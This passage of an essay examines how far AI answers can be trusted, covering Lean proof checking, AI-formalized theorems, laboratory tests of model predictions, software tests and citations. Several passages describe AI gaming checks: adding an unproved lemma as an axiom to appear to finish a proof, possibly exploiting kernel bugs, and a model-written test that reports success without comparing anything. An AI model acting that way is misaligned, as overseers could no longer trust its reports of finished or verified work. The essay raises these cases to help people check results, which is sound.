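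For moral questions, many coherentists follow the philosopher John Rawls, who recommended adjusting general principles and judgements about particular cases until they fit together, a state he called reflective equilibrium. A model can help by finding cases she hasn't considered. If she condemns peat but is happy to heat her house with coal, she has to change one of these views or explain the difference. However, two people can reach equilibria that contradict each other, and a model that defers to her could help her reach either. Coherence constrains the forecast more, because the forecast has to fit with physics and a great many measurements.

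Infinitists may be the most comfortable here, since they don't expect any question to be completely settled. The gardener can hold a view about peat for as long as she can answer the next serious challenge, and drop it when she can't. But a model can supply more reasons for either side, so she would have to look for the challenges she finds hardest to answer.

All three positions let her have an opinion on both questions. They give her little reason to become more confident just because the model agrees about peat, since there is no agreed list of correct moral answers to score it against. She can gain more from an argument she hadn't thought of and can follow herself. For the forecast, she could also ask for predictions about the next five summers and write them down. If they turned out badly, she would have a reason to doubt the method long before the fifty years were up, though five accurate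 predictions would be much weaker evidence about the fiftieth summer.

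## What proof checkers, experiments and written sources establish

A leaf test can give the gardener a result that did not come from her conversation, and other questions have outside checks too. The strictest are in mathematics, where a small program can check each step of a proof and reject the proof if any step is wrong.

### Checking an answer without trusting its source

Multiplying two factors was enough to show that 8,633 isn't prime, but confirming that a number *is* prime takes more work. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 whether 474,397,531 is prime. The model wrote a program that tried every possible divisor up to about 21,781 and found none. A sceptic would have to trust that program, so Bowers and Ludäscher then asked for a certificate, a short calculation that anyone can repeat.

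The method is easier to follow with 11. Dividing 2¹⁰, which is 1,024, by 11 leaves a remainder of 1. Dividing 2⁵ by 11 leaves 10, and dividing 2² by 11 leaves 4. Together these results guarantee that the powers of 2 leave ten different remainders before they repeat, so every number from 1 to 10 appears. If 11 had a smaller factor other than 1, that factor could never be one of these remainders, so 11 is prime.

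For 474,397,531, five such remainders are enough, and a patient person can work them out on a calculator. She then no longer relies on the model for the arithmetic, but she still relies on the theorem that makes the test work. In the last stage of the dialogue, the model wrote a proof of that theorem for Lean to check.

Lean is a proof assistant, a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that a computer has checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Until recently, people had to write such proofs by hand. Formalizing the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about how to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human work. In 2026, Anthropic's models wrote 13 million lines of Lean for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

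Lean can check all this because it is built around a small trusted component, the kernel, as *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) explains. Lean turns every proof into a long series of elementary steps, and the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules. For instance, one rule allows a step from "A" and "if A then B" to "B". The kernel works out what the whole series proves and compares that with the stated theorem. The result does not depend on whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof, or on how persuasive it is.

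A proof checker's kernel checks every lemma, whereas human readers may skim one because the rest of the paper looks right. In 2019 Nathan Keller and Ohad Klein announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, a problem in quantum computing. According to Aaronson's *The Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture (2008-2019)*, they withdrew it after another mathematician found what looked like a fatal flaw in one lemma.

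In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman connects this with Catarina Dutilh Novaes's account of deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a sceptic. On Friedman's view, Lean mechanises the sceptic. It is more manageable than Agrippa's sceptic because it eventually accepts a good proof, but it can do so only because it requires no justification for its own rules.

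### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

In October 2026, models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed in 1999. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of *n* on-off switches meets every condition in a list, where each condition is about three of the switches. Trying every setting takes 2ⁿ attempts. The hypothesis was that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps, for some fixed number *c* above zero.

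In Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), Lance Fortnow gives the running time of OpenAI's method. Leaving out a constant, the fixed *c* is replaced by this fraction:

log log *n* ÷ √(log *n*)

With logarithms to base 2, the fraction is 1 when *n* is 2¹⁶ and 0.5 when *n* is 2²⁵⁶. It approaches zero, though very slowly, so no fixed *c* is small enough to make the hypothesis true.

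OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker result than the paper's theorem, with log log *n* squared. That fraction also shrinks to zero, so the theorem Lean checked refutes the hypothesis too. But a reader who saw "checked in Lean" on the first page could easily assume that Lean had checked the paper's exact theorem.

Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that AI models wrote Anthropic's Lean proof, other copies of the same models reviewed it, and AI models compared it with the printed paper. Copies of a model are likely to share its mistakes, so their review adds little. Lean's kernel checks the steps of the proof regardless of that review, so shared mistakes matter mainly in the comparison with the paper, which the kernel can't make. Anthropic therefore kept the file containing the formal statement short enough for a person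 to read.

Volunteers then did some of the remaining work. Totó Busnello read both companies' formal statements by hand but did not compare them with the papers. Carlos Toledo noticed that both Lean proofs counted steps on a theoretical machine, while the papers gave times for an ordinary computer. Toledo used Claude to write further proofs connecting the two measures, but notes that whether Lean's definition of the hypothesis matches the textbook one "remains a reading, not a theorem".

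Simpler proofs have reduced the dependence on those Lean files, because someone who can follow a short proof doesn't need to know what the files contain. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted theirs within days, leaving out the best possible bounds to make the idea easier to follow. A still simpler proof appeared a month later, and the mathematician John D. Cook introduces it in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026).

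### Whether the statement says what was meant

The Lean manual distinguishes whether a theorem has a valid proof from what the theorem means, and Lean can check only the first. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, shows how easily the meaning can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem says that no whole numbers above zero satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. Someone might write this in Lean using the type of natural numbers and forget that in Lean they include zero. The resulting statement looks right but is false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

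People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. Mistakes that make a theorem too easy to prove are more dangerous. If a slip in a definition meant that no number satisfied a theorem's conditions, Lean would accept a short proof that was valid but worthless.

Sometimes the formal statement is correct but covers less than the paper. Of the 290 OpenAI papers that came with Lean code in October 2026, about 38 had code that didn't state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI had never claimed that it did. One of these papers proves Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper.

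Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, add that checking a theorem doesn't show that the written argument beside it is correct. A model that translates a paper into Lean succeeds if the code compiles, even if it proves the theorem a different way. They report that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, did not correspond to the written one. A reader may then believe the theorem because Lean checked it, but she has no comparable reason to believe the paper's explanation of it.

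There is a proof that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose, but people can still read a particular statement and decide whether it is the one they meant. A model can help by asking what would count as a counterexample or by testing a definition on simple cases, though the user still has to know what she wanted to prove.

### Axioms and the reliability of the checker

Every formal proof also starts from unproved assumptions. Lean's tool for checking untrusted proofs, Comparator, can be set to permit only three standard axioms. The first treats two statements as equal if each implies the other. The second concerns grouping equivalent objects together. The third is a version of the axiom of choice, which allows choosing one element from each set in any collection of non-empty sets, even without a rule for choosing. Mathematicians have used principles like these for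 generations.

A proof can also add axioms, for example to assume an earlier theorem that nobody has formalized yet. Rute (2025) thinks this is sometimes acceptable, but that every extra axiom makes a proof twice as hard to trust. If extra axioms were accepted freely, a model that can't prove a difficult lemma could add it as an axiom and appear to finish the proof.

The kernel is a program, so it can have bugs. Breitner describes a short spike in bugs in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding faults in Lean's kernel and in other checkers. Some people worried that a model might exploit a bug instead of proving the theorem. Breitner had not seen a model do this without being asked, but Lean's manual advises users to apply its strictest checks to AI-written proofs that no one has reviewed.

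The main protection is to run the same proof through several kernels. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four that come with Lean besides the official one. Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, under Breitner's close supervision, along with a proof that it is consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one.

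The official kernel checked that proof. If the kernel has a bug, it might have accepted a faulty argument for con-leche, so the procedure is partly circular. It is still much better than the user's twenty questions about plants, because the official kernel could have rejected the proof. A faulty proof of a new theorem would also have to get past both programs. They could share an error in the underlying logic, but an ordinary programming mistake in one is unlikely to appear in the other.

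The assumption about set theory remains, and some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that a consistent system strong enough for arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. A foundationalist can say that the axioms of set theory are basic, a coherentist can say that a century of successful mathematics supports them, and an infinitist can say that they are open to further argument. None of this gives a working mathematician much reason to doubt a particular theorem.

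### Errors in an accepted proof

The classification of finite simple groups shows that a proof checker's result can also conflict with experts' judgment. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 rotations that leave a cube looking the same. The classification lists all the finite simple groups, the pieces that make up every finite group. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that the original proof ran to roughly 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Over 24 days, Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents that turned the proof into about 43.1 million lines of Lean.

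While formalizing the classification of finite simple groups, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, on which the classification depends (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). Huxiu's Chinese-language report *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) traces the problem to a 1986 claim and gives a counterexample, the group PSL₂(49). It counts 34 significant errors in the literature in total. Axiom's team worked with Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, two veterans of the classification, to prove a new theorem that fills the gap. According to Cook's *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* (2026), the theorem is true, although its proof was wrong.

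For forty years, mathematicians who relied on that article had a true belief but a flawed argument for it. They were probably still justified, since experts had accepted the result and much later work agreed with it. Neither the experts nor the later work had exposed the error. Formalization exposed it because the kernel rejects a false step whether it comes from a respected paper or a model's reply.

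The definitions need a separate check. Buzzard estimates on Xena that about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions are crucial to the meaning of Axiom's theorem. He had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the sporadic groups, which are 26 exceptional cases. He considers Axiom's proof of the theorem by far the strongest evidence that these definitions are right. That is reasonable, because if one of them were wrong, the list would probably be missing a group, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But the proof wouldn't reveal a mistake that made the theorem easier to prove, such as a definition of "simple" that left out some simple groups.

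### Proofs that nobody understands

In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's models to prove the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the zeros of a function closely connected with prime numbers. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives the proof's length as 17.4 million lines of Lean. There was no readable paper. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) puts written versions at more than 250,000 pages, which would take nearly seven years to read at a hundred pages a day.

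The next day, members of the Lean community certified that the code proves the hypothesis as stated in mathlib, Lean's main library. A reliabilist should be willing to believe the result. An internalist can believe it too, because anyone who looks can find the reasons for it. The proof passes several separately written checkers, and the statement comes from a library that human experts have examined.

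Friedman believes theorems that Lean has checked but calls this an appeal to authority. Following Descartes, he holds that a mathematician doesn't *know* a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself. Friedman is partly right, since a person who accepted the Riemann Hypothesis because of a certificate wouldn't see why it is true. But his standard is too strict for justified belief, since hardly anyone who used the classification of finite simple groups had read all 15,000 pages. People who had read the faulty argument could also be convinced by it.

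A certificate doesn't provide the understanding that Hila calls reflective knowledge. Without it, mathematicians can use the theorem but can't easily adapt the proof to another problem. Theoretical computer scientists evidently want this understanding as well as a certificate that the theorem is true. The committee of STOC 2027, one of their leading conferences, observed that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. It now requires every submission to include a video in which an author explains the work.

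The Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture implies that quantum computers gain no dramatic advantage on a certain kind of yes-or-no question about random data. A startup, Physical Superintelligence, proved it in 2026 using an unreleased Claude model, and human experts soon understood the proof. When Aaronson wrote *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026), he hadn't yet understood the proof himself, but he believed it both because it had a Lean certificate and because the experts had gone through it and understood it. The experts could also explain how the main steps connect with what was already known, which Lean's kernel can't do.

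Blanc, Docter and two colleagues (2026) mention that they used Anthropic's public models in writing their exposition, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture*. This may be co-reasoning at its best. The models could suggest what a step was for, the four could check each step for themselves, and they still had the certificate to check against if they and the models had all made the same mistake.

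### Experiments on a model's hypothesis

Empirical claims don't come with certificates of this kind, but a laboratory can test a model's prediction. Researchers at Google and Yale did so in 2025 with C2S-Scale, a language model trained on the activity of genes in single cells. Many tumours escape the immune system because their cells display too few of the protein fragments that immune cells recognise. *How a Gemma model helped discover a new potential cancer therapy pathway* (Azizi and Perozzi, 2025) describes how the model estimated the effects of more than 4,000 drugs on this display. One drug it selected was silmitasertib, which it predicted would help only when some interferon, a signal that immune cells use, was present.

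The team tried this on a type of human cell that was not in the training data. Silmitasertib alone had no effect on the display, and a low dose of interferon had a modest effect. Together they increased it by about 50 per cent. The prediction would have failed if the drug had worked on its own or not at all, and nothing the model had written could affect how the cells responded. This result is much better evidence than any number of further replies explaining why the drug ought to work.

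This result supports only a narrow claim. The experiment used cells in a laboratory, and a patient's tumour is much more complicated. One successful prediction also doesn't show how many of the model's other suggestions would have failed.

An experiment also depends on theory. Laboratories usually measure a display like this by attaching glowing antibodies to the cells and recording the light, so the result depends on the antibodies sticking to the right protein. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis in isolation. If silmitasertib had failed, the model might have been wrong or the dose too low. The gardener's leaf test also depends on theory, because the laboratory reports a percentage of magnesium and someone must already have decided, from earlier trials, what percentage counts as a shortage.

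The assumptions behind an experiment usually have independent support, so relying on them doesn't make the experiment circular. Someone can test the antibody on cells that lack the protein, and growers established the normal range for magnesium long before the gardener had her conversation. The experiment would be circular if the only support for its assumptions came from the model whose hypothesis was being tested.

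### When the same system proposes and interprets

AI systems increasingly do more than suggest hypotheses. Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe Robin, a group of AI agents that looked for treatments for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin proposed helping certain cells at the back of the eye to engulf debris, suggested drugs that might do this, and planned experiments, which people carried out in a laboratory. Robin then analysed the data and suggested what to try next. The drug it settled on, ripasudil, increased engulfing in cultured cells.

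The result still depended on the cells, since ripasudil could have had no effect on them. But Robin produced every hypothesis, experimental plan and data analysis in the main report, and there are usually several reasonable ways to analyse an experiment. Suppose a useless drug has a 5 per cent chance of looking effective in any one analysis, and a useful drug has an 80 per cent chance. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the drug works by 16. But suppose the system tries ten analyses and reports whichever looks best. If their errors are independent, a useless drug will look effective in at least one analysis about 40 per cent of the time. Even if a useful drug always does so, a positive result multiplies the odds by only about 2.5.

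Human scientists do this too, often without noticing. They guard against it by choosing the analysis before they see the data, and by not telling whoever does the measuring which samples received the drug. The same precautions work with a model. Another laboratory can also repeat the experiment, preferably with people who have not read the model's prediction.

### Software that passes its tests

Programmers often let a model write code and run tests on it. Each test is a small experiment with a real result, but the tests cover only the cases someone thought of. Suppose a program treats every fourth year as a leap year. It passes tests of the length of February in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026, but it will be wrong in 2100, which isn't a leap year. If the model that wrote the program also wrote the tests, it may well have left out 2100 for the same reason that it got the rule wrong.

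A model can even write a test that is impossible to fail. In a second case study, Bowers and Ludäscher had a model arrange the arguments from a United States Supreme Court case into a diagram and then write a program to check it. Part of the program is meant to check that the arguments follow the order in which the lawyers filed their briefs. As printed, it reads the names of two briefs and reports that the order is correct without comparing anything, so it would report the same for any diagram.

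Formal proofs about software are stricter, but they have the same limitation as proofs in mathematics. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 translated part of Anthropic's software into Lean, which led to 16 sets of fixes for real bugs. Tolmach and Klaus regard this as a very good way to find mistakes. The proofs don't show that the software is now correct, because they cover only the translated version and the requirements that somebody wrote down.

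### When a citation leads outside the conversation

The gardener can't formalize her question about the tomatoes, and she may not want to pay for a leaf test. She is more likely to ask the model for its sources. If it names a growers' guide with a chapter on magnesium, that citation is only another part of the reply, so it adds little until she opens the guide. There she may find the symptoms described by people who had tested the leaves, and perhaps a paragraph about waterlogging that the reply left out.

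She should check that the source exists and that it supports what the model said. Quotations make this easier. When Bowers and Ludäscher asked for passages from the Supreme Court briefs, the model supplied wording that a reader could search for in the originals. Finding the words in a brief would show that a lawyer made the argument, but not that the argument is good law or that the model had picked the most important passage.

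Citations often fail even these simple checks. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that about 30 per cent of individual statements in GPT-4o's answers to medical questions were not supported by the sources it cited, even with web search. Nearly half of its answers contained at least one such statement. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists judge about 3,000 answers to questions about the news, and 31 per cent had serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions. Newer assistants have replaced the ones in both studies and may do better, but a user can't tell from the presence of a link whether a particular answer is well sourced.

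Even an accurate citation can lead to text that a model wrote. Suppose a website used a model to write an article about yellow tomato leaves. The gardener's model later finds the article online and cites it for the magnesium diagnosis. She opens the page and it says exactly what the reply said. If nobody at the website checked the article against any plants, it adds no more evidence than a follower who repeats whatever the guru says.

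Originality.ai, which sells software for detecting machine-written text, estimated in 2025 that AI had written about one in ten of the sources in Google's AI summaries on subjects such as health and money. Google disputed the figure, saying such detectors are unreliable, and they do sometimes flag human writing as AI or miss AI writing. A model could accurately write up a real greenhouse trial, and a person could copy out a chatbot's answer, so knowing whether AI wrote a source is less useful than knowing who examined the plants and whether the source says how.

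Genuine human sources can be wrong as well. A peer-reviewed article in *Frontiers of Computer Science* claimed to settle a famous open problem by proving that P is not equal to NP. Allender and Williams (2025) replied in *Comment on "SAT Requires Exhaustive Search"* that the article's argument falls far short of a proof because it makes an unwarranted assumption about all possible algorithms for a certain problem. A model could cite the article correctly, and a user who opened it would find the claim there. She would learn that experts reject it only by looking for replies or asking someone who knows the field.

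Asking an expert gives the gardener a check from outside the conversation only if the expert forms a separate judgement. If she describes the symptoms and the magnesium theory to an adviser who then types both into a chatbot, she may get the same reasoning back, presented as a professional's opinion. She would do better to invite the adviser to look at the bed, without mentioning magnesium, because anyone who walked along it would pass the leaking water butt.
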